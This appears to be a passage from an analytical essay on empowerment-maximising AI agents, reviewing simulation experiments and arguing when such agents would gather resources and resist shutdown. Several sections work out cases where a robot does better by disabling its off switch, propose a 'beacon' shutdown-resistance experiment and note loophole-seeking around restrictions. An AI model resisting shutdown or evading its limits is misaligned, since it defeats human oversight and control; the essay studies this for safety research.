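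*The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents will by default treat their goals as settled, so they will lack this reason to defer. It acknowledges rival views, including Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference in training could make it stable. Whichever view is right about other agents, a pure empowerment maximiser has a settled goal. It may be unsure how to gain more control, but not whether to seek it.

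### Self-preservation as a design aim

Salge and Polani regard a robot's drive to preserve itself as useful. In 2017 they proposed a mathematical substitute for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that require robots to protect humans, obey them and protect themselves, in that order. Their proposal replaces the third law with maximising the robot's own empowerment. *Reward is not necessary* similarly proposes an agent that would avoid "death-states" in which it loses control.

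Salge and Polani object to relying on a kill switch for safety because shutting a robot down can do harm: the robot may be performing a vital function or may need to act to prevent damage. They therefore combine three quantities: the robot's empowerment, the human's empowerment, and *human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, which measures how much the human's actions can influence what the robot perceives.

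In one of their simulations, the robot shuts down automatically if it comes within a fixed distance of a person. Its own empowerment is zero inside that distance and low just outside it, so a robot maximising only its own empowerment would keep away. Predicting more accurately where the person is walking would let it stay closer on the side the person is moving away from. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because from there the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it. A robot maximising transfer empowerment would therefore move to where a person can stop it. The two measures conflict because the person and the robot cannot both have full control over where the robot goes.

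The robot's behavior depends on the weights. Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the player's empowerment a weight of 0.5, transfer empowerment from companion to player 0.3, and the companion's own empowerment 0.2. When enemies threatened both characters and the player could survive a hit, the companion saved itself first and then rescued the player. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself.

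With the same weights, a robot could keep its off switch at one horizon and disable it at another. Suppose the switch adds one bit to a human's empowerment and one bit to human-to-robot transfer empowerment. Together these add $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$ to the weighted sum. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the switch lowers the robot's weighted empowerment by $0.2 \times 1.77 = 0.35$ at a twenty-step horizon, so the robot keeps it. At a hundred steps the reduction is $0.2 \times 9.07 = 1.81$, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

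Giving human empowerment strict priority would protect the switch at both horizons, provided that having the switch increases the human's empowerment. Salge and Polani are reluctant to do this because human empowerment can nearly always be increased a little more, so the robot would never pursue its other aims. They conjecture that a robot maximising only human empowerment over a long enough horizon would preserve itself anyway, since a working robot can help people later. Such a robot would have a reason to stay on while it was useful to people, but also a reason to leave them able to turn it off.

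## What empowerment-driven agents have done in experiments

If the argument is right, an agent seeking empowerment will gather resources, reshape its surroundings and stay alive. Between 2014 and 2026, simulated agents did all three, first in small block worlds and then in a large survival game. It is less clear how much of this behaviour came from the empowerment objective and how much from the researchers' choices. None of these agents had an off switch it could disable.

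### Stairs, bridges and lava

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in a world made of blocks, loosely modelled on the game Minecraft. The agent could walk in four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. These twelve actions allow about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, so the program tried 1,000 at random and counted the different places they led to. The agent then took the action that led to the highest count.

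The results depended on the agent's body. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and stacked the blocks into staircases. A flying agent had no use for blocks and cleared them out of its way. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of any hole it dug.

Salge and colleagues then added lava, which kills any agent next to it and so reduces its empowerment to zero. No agent died in about 50 trials with spreading lava. Some agents built a small island, some sealed themselves in a cave, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. In another world, the agent bridged a stream of lava within 50 turns, which gave it access to the larger area on the far side.

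These agents changed their world a great deal, but they could carry only one block, so they owned very little. They also had a perfect model of the world. Their objective counted only their own location, so a block was valuable only for helping them get somewhere.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to estimate five-step empowerment from images, without a perfect model of the environment. In a world of two rooms separated by a locked door, the estimate was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In a corridor with flowing lava, the agent protected itself with a wall of bricks.

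In a third test, a predator chased the agent and moved it to a random place whenever it caught the agent. The agent learned to escape, although capture did it no lasting harm. This is probably because a random move wipes out the effect of whatever the agent was doing, temporarily lowering its empowerment. Of the early results, this comes closest to an agent avoiding an interruption.

### One policy to find options and another to use them

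In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues tried to produce the same kinds of behaviour in much larger worlds. They trained two policies together. An option-seeking policy steers the agent towards states where it can do many different things. A skill policy then carries out one randomly chosen skill from wherever the option-seeking policy stopped. In the survival game Crafter, the option-seeking policy controls the first 100 steps of each run and the skill policy controls up to 900 more.

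The reward for both comes from the classifier, which guesses a skill from the state where it began ($s_0$) and a later state ($s_+$). Its score for one guess is

$$\log_2 \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s_+)}{p(z)}$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of the skill before the classifier has seen anything and $q$ is the probability it gives to that skill afterwards. Suppose there are eight equally likely skills. A classifier that learns nothing from the two states still gives the right skill a probability of 1/8 and scores 0 bits. If it gives the right skill a probability of 1/2, it scores 2 bits, and if it is certain, it scores 3. The actual system has a continuous range of skills, but the principle is the same.

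The skill policy learns to make its skills easy to tell apart. The option-seeking policy's reward is the average estimated score of eight randomly chosen skills from the current state. In Crafter, a player carrying nothing has few quick ways to change its inventory, so different skills have similar effects. A player with wood and a crafting table can make a sword or a pickaxe, and the classifier can identify which one the player made.

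In theory, the average is a lower bound on potential empowerment, because the agent may not have learned the best skills for a state. For example, a furnace adds nothing to the estimate until the agent has learned to use it. The option-seeking policy therefore seeks states where the agent already knows how to do many things, and these may offer much less empowerment than the states an ideal maximiser would seek.

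The skills also have to be learned in the places that the option-seeking policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the same starting state, the skills still became meaningful, but the option-seeking policy no longer reliably found good positions. In Crafter, it unlocked few achievements.

### The ant, the ball and the blocks

The same method controlled the simulated four-legged robot, or "ant", that went to the middle of its arena or to the ball, depending on which variables counted. Once it was there, the skill policy took over. Different skills moved the robot outwards from the middle in different directions, or made it kick or dribble the ball in different directions.

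In a third task, a gripper and three cubes were in the corner of a walled play area, and the objective counted only the cubes' positions. The option-seeking policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, as a pure maximiser of potential empowerment should. The skills then knocked the cubes in different directions.

Ji and colleagues compared their method with two older ones, including Mohamed and Rezende's. Neither older method got the ant to the middle of the arena or kept the gripper near the cubes. One sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where there are fewer ways to move it. Ji and colleagues had to write part of the older methods' code themselves because the full code was not public, so the originals might have done better.

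These results support the claim that empowerment draws an agent towards objects it can influence. But the robots had no resources to collect or use up, and nothing threatened them.

### Gathering and building in Crafter

In the game Crafter, the player needs food, water and sleep, has to fend off zombies and skeletons, and can turn raw materials into tools. The game lists 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Ji and colleagues used a fast version called Craftax-Classic and gave the agent no reward for achievements, but it still unlocked seven or eight of them per run. They report that the best earlier agent without external rewards unlocked about 5.5.

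In one example run, the option-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. In other examples, agents dodged and killed enemies. Early in training, some agents learned to surround themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night.

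The example run supports the argument in one important way, because the agent gathered wood and made a tool while it was seeking options, before any skill gave it a use for them. The total of seven or eight achievements is weaker evidence because it also includes what the agent did under the skill policy, whose task is to produce recognisable results and which controls up to 900 of the 1,000 steps. Each achievement also counts only once per run, so the score cannot show whether the agent would have kept gathering after it had enough.

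The 5.5 comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), whose agent had almost the opposite objective. It received a reward for reaching states from which the future was hard to predict, whereas a skill adds to empowerment only if its results are recognisable. Yet this agent also learned to gather and craft, and it unlocked more achievements than the other curiosity-driven agents in the study. Some gathering in Crafter therefore doesn't require a drive for control. The two projects also used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference of about two achievements.

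A better comparison is with an agent that received one point for every step it stayed alive. Ji and colleagues report that this agent learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting, though they give no scores for it. Surviving in Crafter evidently doesn't require many tools, at least for as long as this agent survived, so the empowerment-driven agent's tools were probably more than a by-product of its efforts to stay alive.

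### How much gathering the designers built in

In Crafter, the classifier's only input was the player's inventory, 12 numbers for materials and tools. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent can also gain empowerment by controlling those, for instance through a skill that lowers its own health.

This choice explains much of the gathering. If only the inventory counts, the classifier can recognise a skill only by what the agent has collected, made or used up. An agent with no materials and no way to get any has zero empowerment by definition, however freely it can move. The argument needs support for its claim that resources open up more outcomes, but in this experiment the claim held largely because of the settings.

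The agent still had to find the materials, discover what they were for and do things in the right order, without any reward for achievements. Survival was built in to a lesser degree, because health did not count towards empowerment. The agent had a reason to avoid zombies only because a dead player can no longer change its inventory.

The shelters are harder to interpret. Placing a sapling or crafting table uses up materials, so it changes the inventory whether or not an enemy is nearby. An agent that was only using up its materials in recognisable ways could therefore end up behind a wall of tables. Ji and colleagues report that the agent built the shelters when enemies appeared, which suggests defence. A run without enemies would help show whether that was the reason.

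If the classifier had seen only the player's position, the agent might have behaved more like the one in the block world, collecting materials to get past obstacles and ignoring the rest. If it had seen everything, the agent might have gained empowerment by controlling trivial things. Either version would have been a harder test of the argument than a classifier that saw the inventory.

### The reward that produced the most achievements

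For part of the training, the skill policy's reward did not correspond to empowerment. The full formula is

$$r = f(z) - \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(z_j)}\right)$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's raw score for the skill in use and the sum runs over that skill and many random alternatives, 1,024 in all. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward is strict: a skill does well only if it fits the outcome better than the alternatives do. At $\lambda = 0$, it is loose, and only the raw score matters.

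Suppose there are only two skills, and an outcome scores $d$ for the one in use and $-d$ for the other. If $d$ rises from 1 to 3, the loose reward triples, but the strict reward rises only from 0.57 to 0.69, almost exactly its maximum of one bit (0.693 in the natural logarithms used here). Once the classifier can tell the skills apart, making their results more different barely raises the strict reward but keeps raising the loose one, so the loose reward encourages the agent to explore.

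In the main experiment, $\lambda$ was 0 for the first 30% of training, rose steadily to 1 over the next 50%, and stayed there. Ji and colleagues also tried keeping it fixed:

| Reward for the skill policy | Achievements per run | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Loose throughout | more than 9 | not a valid estimate |
| Loose at first, strict later | 7 to 8 | highest |
| Strict throughout | far fewer | much lower |

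The agent with the most achievements was thus the one whose reward was least connected to empowerment. A sceptic could conclude that exploration caused the resource gathering and that the drive for control added little or even hindered it.

The last column suggests a different explanation. The agent trained with the strict reward throughout also scored poorly on the strict measure, so it had probably settled on poor skills before it discovered what was possible in the game. The agent that began with the loose reward reached higher empowerment and gathered more. If higher empowerment generally goes with gathering more, a better learner with the strict reward would also gather more. However, another variant did not fit this pattern. When the classifier estimated a slightly different quantity that did not hold the starting state fixed, the achievement scores were high but the empowerment estimate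 collapsed.

It also matters when the agent reached seven or eight achievements. The paper's main text mentions 1 billion steps in the game, while its list of settings gives 2 billion per training run. Both could be right if the agent reached that level halfway through training. But at that point $\lambda$ was only 0.4, so the reward was still closer to loose than to strict.

Ji and colleagues' settings also include 0.9 extra simulated steps for every counted step to train the classifier, so a full training run took about 3.8 billion steps in all. They say the earlier method reached its 5.5 achievements with the same amount of training, but that comparison apparently leaves out the extra steps.

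Ji and colleagues averaged the scores over five training runs with different random seeds for the main version and three for each variant, and they tested every run in 128 new worlds. The descriptions of behaviour are based on less evidence, since each of the main examples of tool-making, building and fighting comes from a single seed. They show building in the other four seeds too, but in runs they selected. They do not report how often the agents built shelters or whether the shelters kept them alive.

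### People playing the same game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared 24 adults, 26 children and several kinds of AI agent in a slightly simplified version of the game Crafter. The people played for up to 20 minutes with no score and no stated goal. None of the agents was rewarded for empowerment. The researchers calculated empowerment afterwards for both the people and the agents, using records of their actions and what happened next.

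Players with higher empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. The variety of situations players had seen grew quickly and then levelled off, while their empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may be the better guide early in exploration and control the better guide later.

This is weak evidence that people gather things because they want control. Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment one action ahead and summed it over all the states in a player's record, treating any action the player had not tried as if its result were random. A player who makes more tools passes through more states, and each state can add to the total. The measure also rises as players find out what their actions do, even if they own nothing new. Some of the correlation with achievements therefore comes from how the measure works. Lidayan and colleagues also warn that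 the sample was small and that the results are sensitive to how they grouped similar states.

They also trained an agent with rewards for achievements and for maintaining its health. Its empowerment was similar to that of a novelty-seeking agent, and both scored higher than the children. So an agent can gain considerable control over its world while pursuing other goals.

Lidayan and colleagues cite a more direct test by Brändle and colleagues (2023), who studied people playing Little Alchemy, a game about combining elements to make new ones. Players appeared to favour actions that gave them more options later in the game. This looks more like seeking empowerment, although in that game having more ingredients is much the same as having more options.

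*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes using empowerment to gauge what an agent built on a language model can do on a web page or in a code editor, without setting it a particular goal. An agent stuck in a loop reaches few states, so it scores low. As in the study of Crafter players, the researchers measure empowerment, but the agents are not trying to increase it.

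### The missing shutdown experiment

The agents learned to avoid lava, predators and zombies, all of which can stop an agent from acting, but none of these threats is a person with the authority to switch the agent off. The closest existing test is probably Salge and Polani's simulation, in which a robot could avoid its automatic shutdown by keeping away from people but could not disable the shutdown mechanism.

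A direct test could add a beacon to a game like Crafter. While the beacon stands, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of freezing for the rest of the run. The agent can remove this risk by knocking the beacon down, which takes 20 steps.

If the argument is right, the agent should knock down the beacon only when its discount factor is above about 0.976. This assumes that skills take effect at once, that a frozen player observes nothing, and that demolition takes 20 steps, which count as zero empowerment, and has no other drawback. It also assumes one discount factor for both horizons, as in the 2026 papers. At 0.95, the value in the Crafter runs, an agent expects a total of 14.0 times its normal one-step empowerment if it leaves the beacon alone and 5.9 times if it knocks it down. At 0.99, the totals are 25.0 and 66.9.

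Researchers would need to vary the two horizons separately, because a patient agent with a short empowerment horizon should also have a reason to knock the beacon down. They would need to give the option-seeking policy much more than 100 steps, which would also show whether it keeps collecting materials after it has all it can use.

The choice of counted variables could also change the result in less obvious ways. If the classifier's input includes a frozen player's inventory, it can often identify which skill the player was using before it froze. Freezing then removes less empowerment than it would if the observation went blank, so the agent has less reason to prevent it. If the input includes the beacon, the agent may knock it down because that gives it one more skill the classifier can recognise. Dummy beacons that never freeze anyone would test for this. Only a tendency to knock down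 real beacons more often than dummies would count as resistance to shutdown.

The experiment should also vary what triggers the shutdown. In one version, the player would freeze at random, and in another, only if it entered a forbidden area or attacked the beacon. A longer horizon should make the agent more likely to attack the beacon in the first version and less likely in the second, provided that obedience reliably keeps it running. An agent that simply tended to break things would not show this pattern.

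The experiment should also test two other agents with the same beacon, one rewarded for staying alive and one rewarded for achievements. If they knocked it down as often as the empowerment-driven agent did, the experiment would show that agents in general resist shutdown when it reduces their reward, and we would learn little about empowerment in particular.

An agent might leave the beacon standing only because it failed to learn what the beacon does, which would not refute the argument. Experiments should therefore start with a grid small enough for a computer to work out the best policy exactly, so that researchers can tell whether the agent failed to learn or the prediction was wrong.

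## Why empowerment as computed today is short-sighted and local, and whether that will last

The agents in Crafter gathered wood and made tools, but they hardly planned for the distant future. Their discount factor of 0.95 gave them an average look-ahead of 20 steps in runs of 1,000. A critic of the acquisition argument can use facts like this to make a strong case. Computing exact empowerment over a long horizon takes far too much computation, and every practical method saves computation by shortening the horizon or leaving out some of what the agent could do. If so, nobody could build the far-sighted agent in the argument.

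The short horizon was also deliberate, because the inventors of empowerment wanted a measure that an agent could use with only local knowledge. Salge and colleagues compare it with pain. An animal that touches fire pulls away because it hurts, without working out how a burn would affect its chances of survival. Empowerment is meant to be a similarly quick signal, and it would lose that advantage if it required a forecast of the agent's whole future.

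### What exact calculation costs

The simplest exact method tries every sequence of actions. The maze agent has five actions, so there are $5^n$ sequences of $n$ steps. For one starting cell, a computer that checked a million sequences per second would need about 3 milliseconds for five steps and about three years for twenty. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues note in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2024) that nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works for every kind of system.

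In a maze, most of this work is unnecessary, because many sequences end in the same cell. Twenty steps on an open grid can reach only 841 cells. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv therefore lengthen the sequences one step at a time and keep only one for each state reached. In one of their puzzles, where a player pushes three boxes around a small map, the 268 million possible sequences of 14 moves lead to only 229 states. Even if the program kept 229 sequences at every step, it would check only 12,824 extensions.

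This trick works much less well in the worlds that matter most to the acquisition argument. Each series of symbols in a long notebook leaves a different page, so the program has no duplicates to discard. It also has none to discard for the shopper with 100 skills and plenty of money, whose million sequences of three actions led to a million outcomes. A long horizon matters most where the number of outcomes keeps growing, which is also where counting them is hardest. A formula can sometimes replace the count, as it does for the notebook, but only if somebody already knows how that part of the world works.

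Noise and feedback add to the computation required. When results are uncertain, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with all sequences equally likely and repeatedly shifts probability towards those with the most distinctive results. If the agent can also react to what it observes, it has to choose among plans instead of fixed sequences. With five actions, two steps and five possible observations in between, there are 15,625 plans, compared with 25 fixed sequences.

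Leaving out the agent's reactions can make it look less capable than it is. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that letting the agent react and counting everything that happens along the way never lowers measured empowerment and may raise it.

### Shortcuts and what they leave out

A more drastic shortcut is to keep only a handful of sequences. In a grid with walls, Anthony and colleagues cut 4,096 six-step sequences down to four. The four went in different directions, and one very often passed through a doorway. Salge and colleagues describe how the program can then repeat the process from the end of each surviving sequence. Three rounds cover 18 steps and require 86,016 sequences instead of 69 billion. However, the program drops any route that looks poor after six steps, even if it leads somewhere excellent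 on the seventh.

Robots pose a different problem because their positions and speeds vary continuously. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) randomly sample the possible results of each action sequence and estimate how easily an observer could confuse them. Their agent also learns from experience how the world responds. But the number of sequences still grows exponentially with the horizon, and Salge and colleagues report that the calculations were too slow to run on a robot as it moved.

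Tiomkin and colleagues avoid listing sequences altogether. They assume that the agent's pushes and the random disturbances are both small, so that doubling a push doubles its effect. Empowerment in bits is then

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\sigma_i} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho_i\sigma_i)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is how strongly one pattern of pushes affects later states, and $\sigma_i$ is the power the agent puts into that pattern, out of a fixed total. A pattern with $\rho_i\sigma_i = 15$ contributes two bits, and one with $\rho_i\sigma_i = 63$ contributes three. A controller based on this method balanced an upside-down pendulum without any reward for doing so.

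The method calculates how slight nudges would change what would happen if the agent did nothing. This works for a pendulum, but slight nudges do not pick up a key, complete a purchase or throw a switch, so the method would not count a robot arm's ability to take a key resting near it. The controller also picks whichever action raises empowerment most at the next step, so it can get stuck at a local maximum even when a higher one is nearby.

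Mohamed and Rezende showed in 2015 that neural networks can learn to estimate empowerment from experience. According to Ji and colleagues, a later method, LatentGCE, needs to sample enough of the action sequences available in high-empowerment regions, which gets harder as the world gets more complex. Their own method averages over eight random skills whether each one runs for 20 steps or 2,000, so the number of things to try does not depend directly on the horizon. However, it misses any abilities the agent has not learned.

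The look-ahead of 20 steps in Crafter was therefore a setting, and the method could have handled a longer one. It was still short, since 95% of the final observations came within 59 steps and a reward 100 steps away counted for 0.6% of an immediate one. For the simulated ant and the gripper, Ji and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an average look-ahead of 100 steps in runs of 400. Raising the factor adds no sequences to the calculation, but it may make learning slower and less stable because distant results depend on more chance events.

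### Control that the agent cannot predict

Faster computers would not help an agent whose actions have no lasting effect. Suppose an agent sets a lamp to red or green and looks at it again later. At each step in between, the lamp has a 1% chance of switching to the other colour.

| Steps until the agent looks | Chance that the lamp is the wrong colour | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.92 bits |
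| 5 | 4.8% | 0.72 bits |
| 20 | 16.6% | 0.35 bits |
| 100 | 43.4% | 0.01 bits |

After a hundred steps, the original choice has almost no effect on what the agent sees. But if the agent can return and set the lamp again just before it looks, it keeps 0.92 bits of empowerment however long it waits. Noise gradually erases the effect of a single action, but not necessarily the ability to act again later. So noise is a weaker objection to the acquisition argument than it first appears, because money, tools and access to the lamp are valuable for what they let the agent do later.

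An agent's ignorance can have the same effect as noise. Anthony and colleagues put a player on top of a wall between two rooms. It could drop into either room but could not climb back. When both rooms were normal, it chose each about half the time. They then changed the eastern room so that, in half of all runs, every direction was mixed up (north became south, south became east, and so on). With this change, the player chose the western room in all 1,000 runs.

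In the eastern room, each action had the same effect throughout a run, but the player did not know which set of directions applied. In the open part of that room, this uncertainty cuts one-step empowerment from two bits to one. But a single trial move would reveal the directions, and the player would then have full control. An agent that took this into account would value the eastern room nearly as much as the western one.

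Better knowledge therefore lengthens the useful horizon of an agent that already cares about distant outcomes. Real randomness still limits that horizon however much the agent learns, though the agent can sometimes reduce the randomness by changing its situation. In the same study, the player in a game based on Pac-Man often moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost was right behind it. That ghost's moves were then completely predictable, which gave the player more control over what happened next.

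### What a short horizon misses

A short horizon matters less if nearby conditions are a good guide to distant ones. In the maze, five-step empowerment roughly indicated how central a cell was. Salge and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Tom Anthony and others found a similar pattern in a box-pushing world and in random networks. Nobody knows in general when this works. It should work best where the same rules apply everywhere, and it fails if something decisive lies just beyond the horizon.

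Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and take them to a destination. Empowerment was higher within two steps of the waiting passenger, because the taxi could get there and still have an action left for the pick-up. Once the passenger was on board, empowerment was higher around the destination for the same reason. The measure therefore picked out both stages of the job, though the agent hadn't been told what the job was. But because the measure is local, it gave a taxi four steps from the passenger no indication of which way to go.

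A longer look-ahead can also reverse a player's decision to interfere with its surroundings. In another test by Anthony and colleagues, a box blocked a doorway and the player chose four moves. When it also considered what it could do in three further moves, it nearly always pushed the box aside or through the door. When it considered five further moves, it usually stood next to the box and left it alone, so it could still do either later. That position gave it 38 possible outcomes, compared with 31 if it cleared the door at once.

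In the Pac-Man game, looking further ahead did not help a player that valued only its present options. Anthony and colleagues let it choose sequences of one to four moves, and at every length it made no effort to avoid the ghosts. A position where a ghost had caught it counted as one more place it could end up. The player survived longer once it also gave weight to the options it would have after its chosen moves, even one move further on.

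### Long plans from short measurements

Agents usually do this with a *value function*, which stores the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. If the reward is empowerment, the value function satisfies

$$V(s) = \mathcal{E}(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The agent improves its estimate for each state using its estimates for neighbouring states, so information about a distant place spreads back one step at a time. In the 100-cell maze with $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 passes over the map reduce the initial error to 1%. With five actions per cell, that comes to some 230,000 calculations. Doubling the look-ahead only doubles the number of passes.

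*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) points out that in 2015 Mohamed and Rezende already discussed using empowerment as a reward in long-term planning. Long planning horizons have therefore been computationally feasible for years, at least in worlds small enough to map or regular enough for a neural network to learn. Exponential growth in computation is mainly a problem for long empowerment horizons.

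Skills also avoid part of that problem. Jung and colleagues note that a sequence of actions can serve as one action at a higher level of decision-making. An agent that can evaluate at most a million sequences can look eight steps ahead using five basic moves, or three days ahead using 100 day-long skills. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent uses abstract goals to plan far into the future, then judges the plan by how much empowerment the agent would gain.

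Recent work has also moved beyond small grid worlds. In October 2025, Schneider and colleagues left it to future research to estimate their sum over many horizons efficiently in larger worlds. A year later, Ji and colleagues had agents seeking estimated empowerment in Crafter. Their method doesn't compute the same sum and looks only a short way ahead, but it removes much of the reason to think that empowerment would stay confined to small grid worlds.

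An agent can accumulate a lot without a long horizon, if each stage soon makes up for the empowerment it takes away. Suppose a project keeps the agent's empowerment one bit lower while the work lasts and half a bit higher at every later step. A project of $d$ steps is worthwhile if $\gamma^d > 2/3$. With the Crafter agents' discount factor of 0.95, an agent would accept a project of up to seven steps and turn down one of eight, so short-sightedness rules out large investments whose gains come late. But the agent would take on one-step projects one after another for as long as it found them, and a hundred of them would raise its empowerment by 50 bits.

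### The hovering co-pilot

The co-pilot in *Assistance via Empowerment*, which keeps a spacecraft hovering, is a standard example of short-sighted empowerment. Cannell replies that it would land if the game were longer and fuel were limited. A simple calculation shows how far this is true.

Suppose that the pilot has 5 bits of empowerment at every step while the craft hovers and 4 bits during and after a landing. If the craft can hover forever, no discount factor makes landing worthwhile. Now suppose that the craft crashes when it runs out of fuel, that the pilot has no empowerment after a crash, and that landing takes 20 steps. Once there is only just enough fuel left to land, landing is the better choice if

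$$\frac{4}{1-\gamma} > \frac{5(1-\gamma^{20})}{1-\gamma}$$

which means a $\gamma$ above about 0.92. So Cannell is right that a co-pilot that looks far enough ahead would land. But with enough fuel for 2,000 steps, it would hover for the first 1,980, whatever the pilot wanted. A longer horizon prevents the crash but doesn't make the co-pilot help with a landing now.

A critic of Cannell's essay argued that an assistant with too short a horizon would neglect its user's future, while one with too long a horizon would never let the user spend any money. Cannell answered that much spending, though not all of it, turns one kind of empowerment into another, as when a person pays for an evening out and strengthens a friendship.

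### Limits that will last and limits that will not

Cannell expects horizons to lengthen as AI improves, arguing that discounting comes from uncertainty about the future and that more capable agents are less uncertain. This is plausible for an agent that is short-sighted because it predicts badly. If its designers gave it a discount factor of 0.999 and a poor model of the world, its behaviour might look harmless until the model improved. It could then start making longer plans without any change to its objective.

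It is less plausible for an agent whose objective contains a low discount factor. Such an agent may be able to predict events a year away and still give them almost no weight. It also has no obvious reason to make itself more patient. It would judge that change by its current objective, and a more patient version would give up near-term empowerment that the current version values more. The discount factor should therefore stay low until a designer changes it.

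Most of the limits on today's agents therefore come from engineering or choice. True randomness is a fundamental limit, and so is the loss of any preference between states in a small world where every move is reversible. Exact calculation may remain infeasible in rich worlds, but to gather resources an agent only needs to rank a state with tools above one without them.

A designer who wants a short-sighted agent should shorten both the empowerment horizon and the discount horizon, because a patient agent that measures empowerment only one step ahead can still have a strong reason to disable its off switch. The designer should also set the limit in minutes or hours, not in steps. Looking 20 steps ahead covers two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second, but more than three hours if each step is a ten-minute job. Adding skills that take longer to carry out could therefore lengthen the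 agent's horizon in real time, even if the discount factor stays the same.

However, short horizons can make agents less useful, as with the game companion that sometimes shot its player, so designers will be tempted to lengthen them. They may be less tempted if they have better learning algorithms, since Schneider and colleagues found no clear benefit from training on empowerment first with PPO, a widely used algorithm.

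Small gains can add up even for a short-sighted agent, so a designer might also cap what it can own or return its possessions to a fixed level at regular intervals. A short horizon would then help protect the cap, because the agent would have little incentive to pursue a slow plan to get around it, but it wouldn't make a quick workaround any less attractive.

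## How a built-in drive for control differs from power sought as a means

A short horizon or a cap on possessions limits how much control an empowerment maximiser gathers, but the agent would still take more if it could. Other agents may gather control only as a means to another goal. A robot built to make paper clips needs wire, electricity and a factory, even if its only objective is to make paper clips. Critics doubt that agents like this robot would seek much power, but some of their doubts do not apply to an agent whose objective rewards control directly.

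### Why almost any goal may call for power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost every kind of goal-seeking AI system will try to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives because systems will have them unless designers explicitly counteract them. Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 into what is now known as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

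The paper-clip robot has a reason to survive because it will make fewer clips if somebody destroys it. Tarsney (2025) suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many of the proposed convergent goals are forms of power-seeking. Staying alive, owning resources and having information all increase an agent's ability to get what it wants. Turner and colleagues' theorems about randomly chosen reward functions give this reasoning some mathematical support.

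The paper-clip robot has a strong reason to resist any change of goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer clips. An empowerment maximiser, by contrast, might accept a new goal that left its options open.

### Where the two motives part

| | Power as a means | Terminal control drive |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A goal that more power would help with | Any chance of more empowerment |
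| After the task | Stops, if the task has a definite end | Continues |
| Spending power | Whenever it helps the goal enough | Only to gain more control |
| A goal that needs little power | Little or no power-seeking | No effect on the drive |
| What removes it | Changing the goal, or making extra power useless for it | Changing the objective that rewards control |

Giving an agent a definite task does not by itself limit how much power it seeks. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver one parcel by Friday. It has a 50% chance of failing, and each spare van it fetches halves that chance. Each trip to fetch a van carries a 1% risk of an accident that ruins the delivery. The robot does best with five spares. The fifth cuts the chance of failure from 3.1% to 1.6%, which outweighs the 1% risk, but a sixth would cut it only to 0.8%. If the trips were free and safe, the robot would have a reason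 to keep fetching vans until Friday, since each one would make success slightly more likely.

Suppose instead that an empowerment maximiser gains one bit from each van, and that an accident would permanently end all its control. With the same 1% risk per trip, it would keep making trips until it had 99 bits. If the trips were free and safe, it would have no reason to stop on Friday or any other day.

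Both agents may give up resources. The delivery robot would give up every van in exchange for a guaranteed delivery, but the empowerment maximiser would give up a van only for something that increased its control overall.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two cases in which instrumental drives do not apply. An AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible has no reason to accumulate them. If two AIs share a goal, the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. An empowerment maximiser would not destroy itself for a stronger AI unless its objective also counted the other AI's control as its own.

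Designers can therefore weaken instrumental power-seeking by choosing a modest task and supplying everything it requires. Forbidding particular methods is less reliable. Omohundro points out that a system averse to changing its own machine code might hire outsiders to do it, or build a new layer of software on top. An empowerment maximiser has the same reason to look for loopholes, and would keep looking for them after the task was done.

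An agent that seeks power only as a means, rather than as an end, might also leave plenty for others. Suppose a chef wants a restaurant to succeed and has to bake one cake. The chef will not grab all the clean plates and counter space, because the restaurant's other dishes need them too. Max Harms objects that chefs in a restaurant are considerate because they all work towards the same end. A robot pursuing its own end has no such reason to leave resources for strangers.

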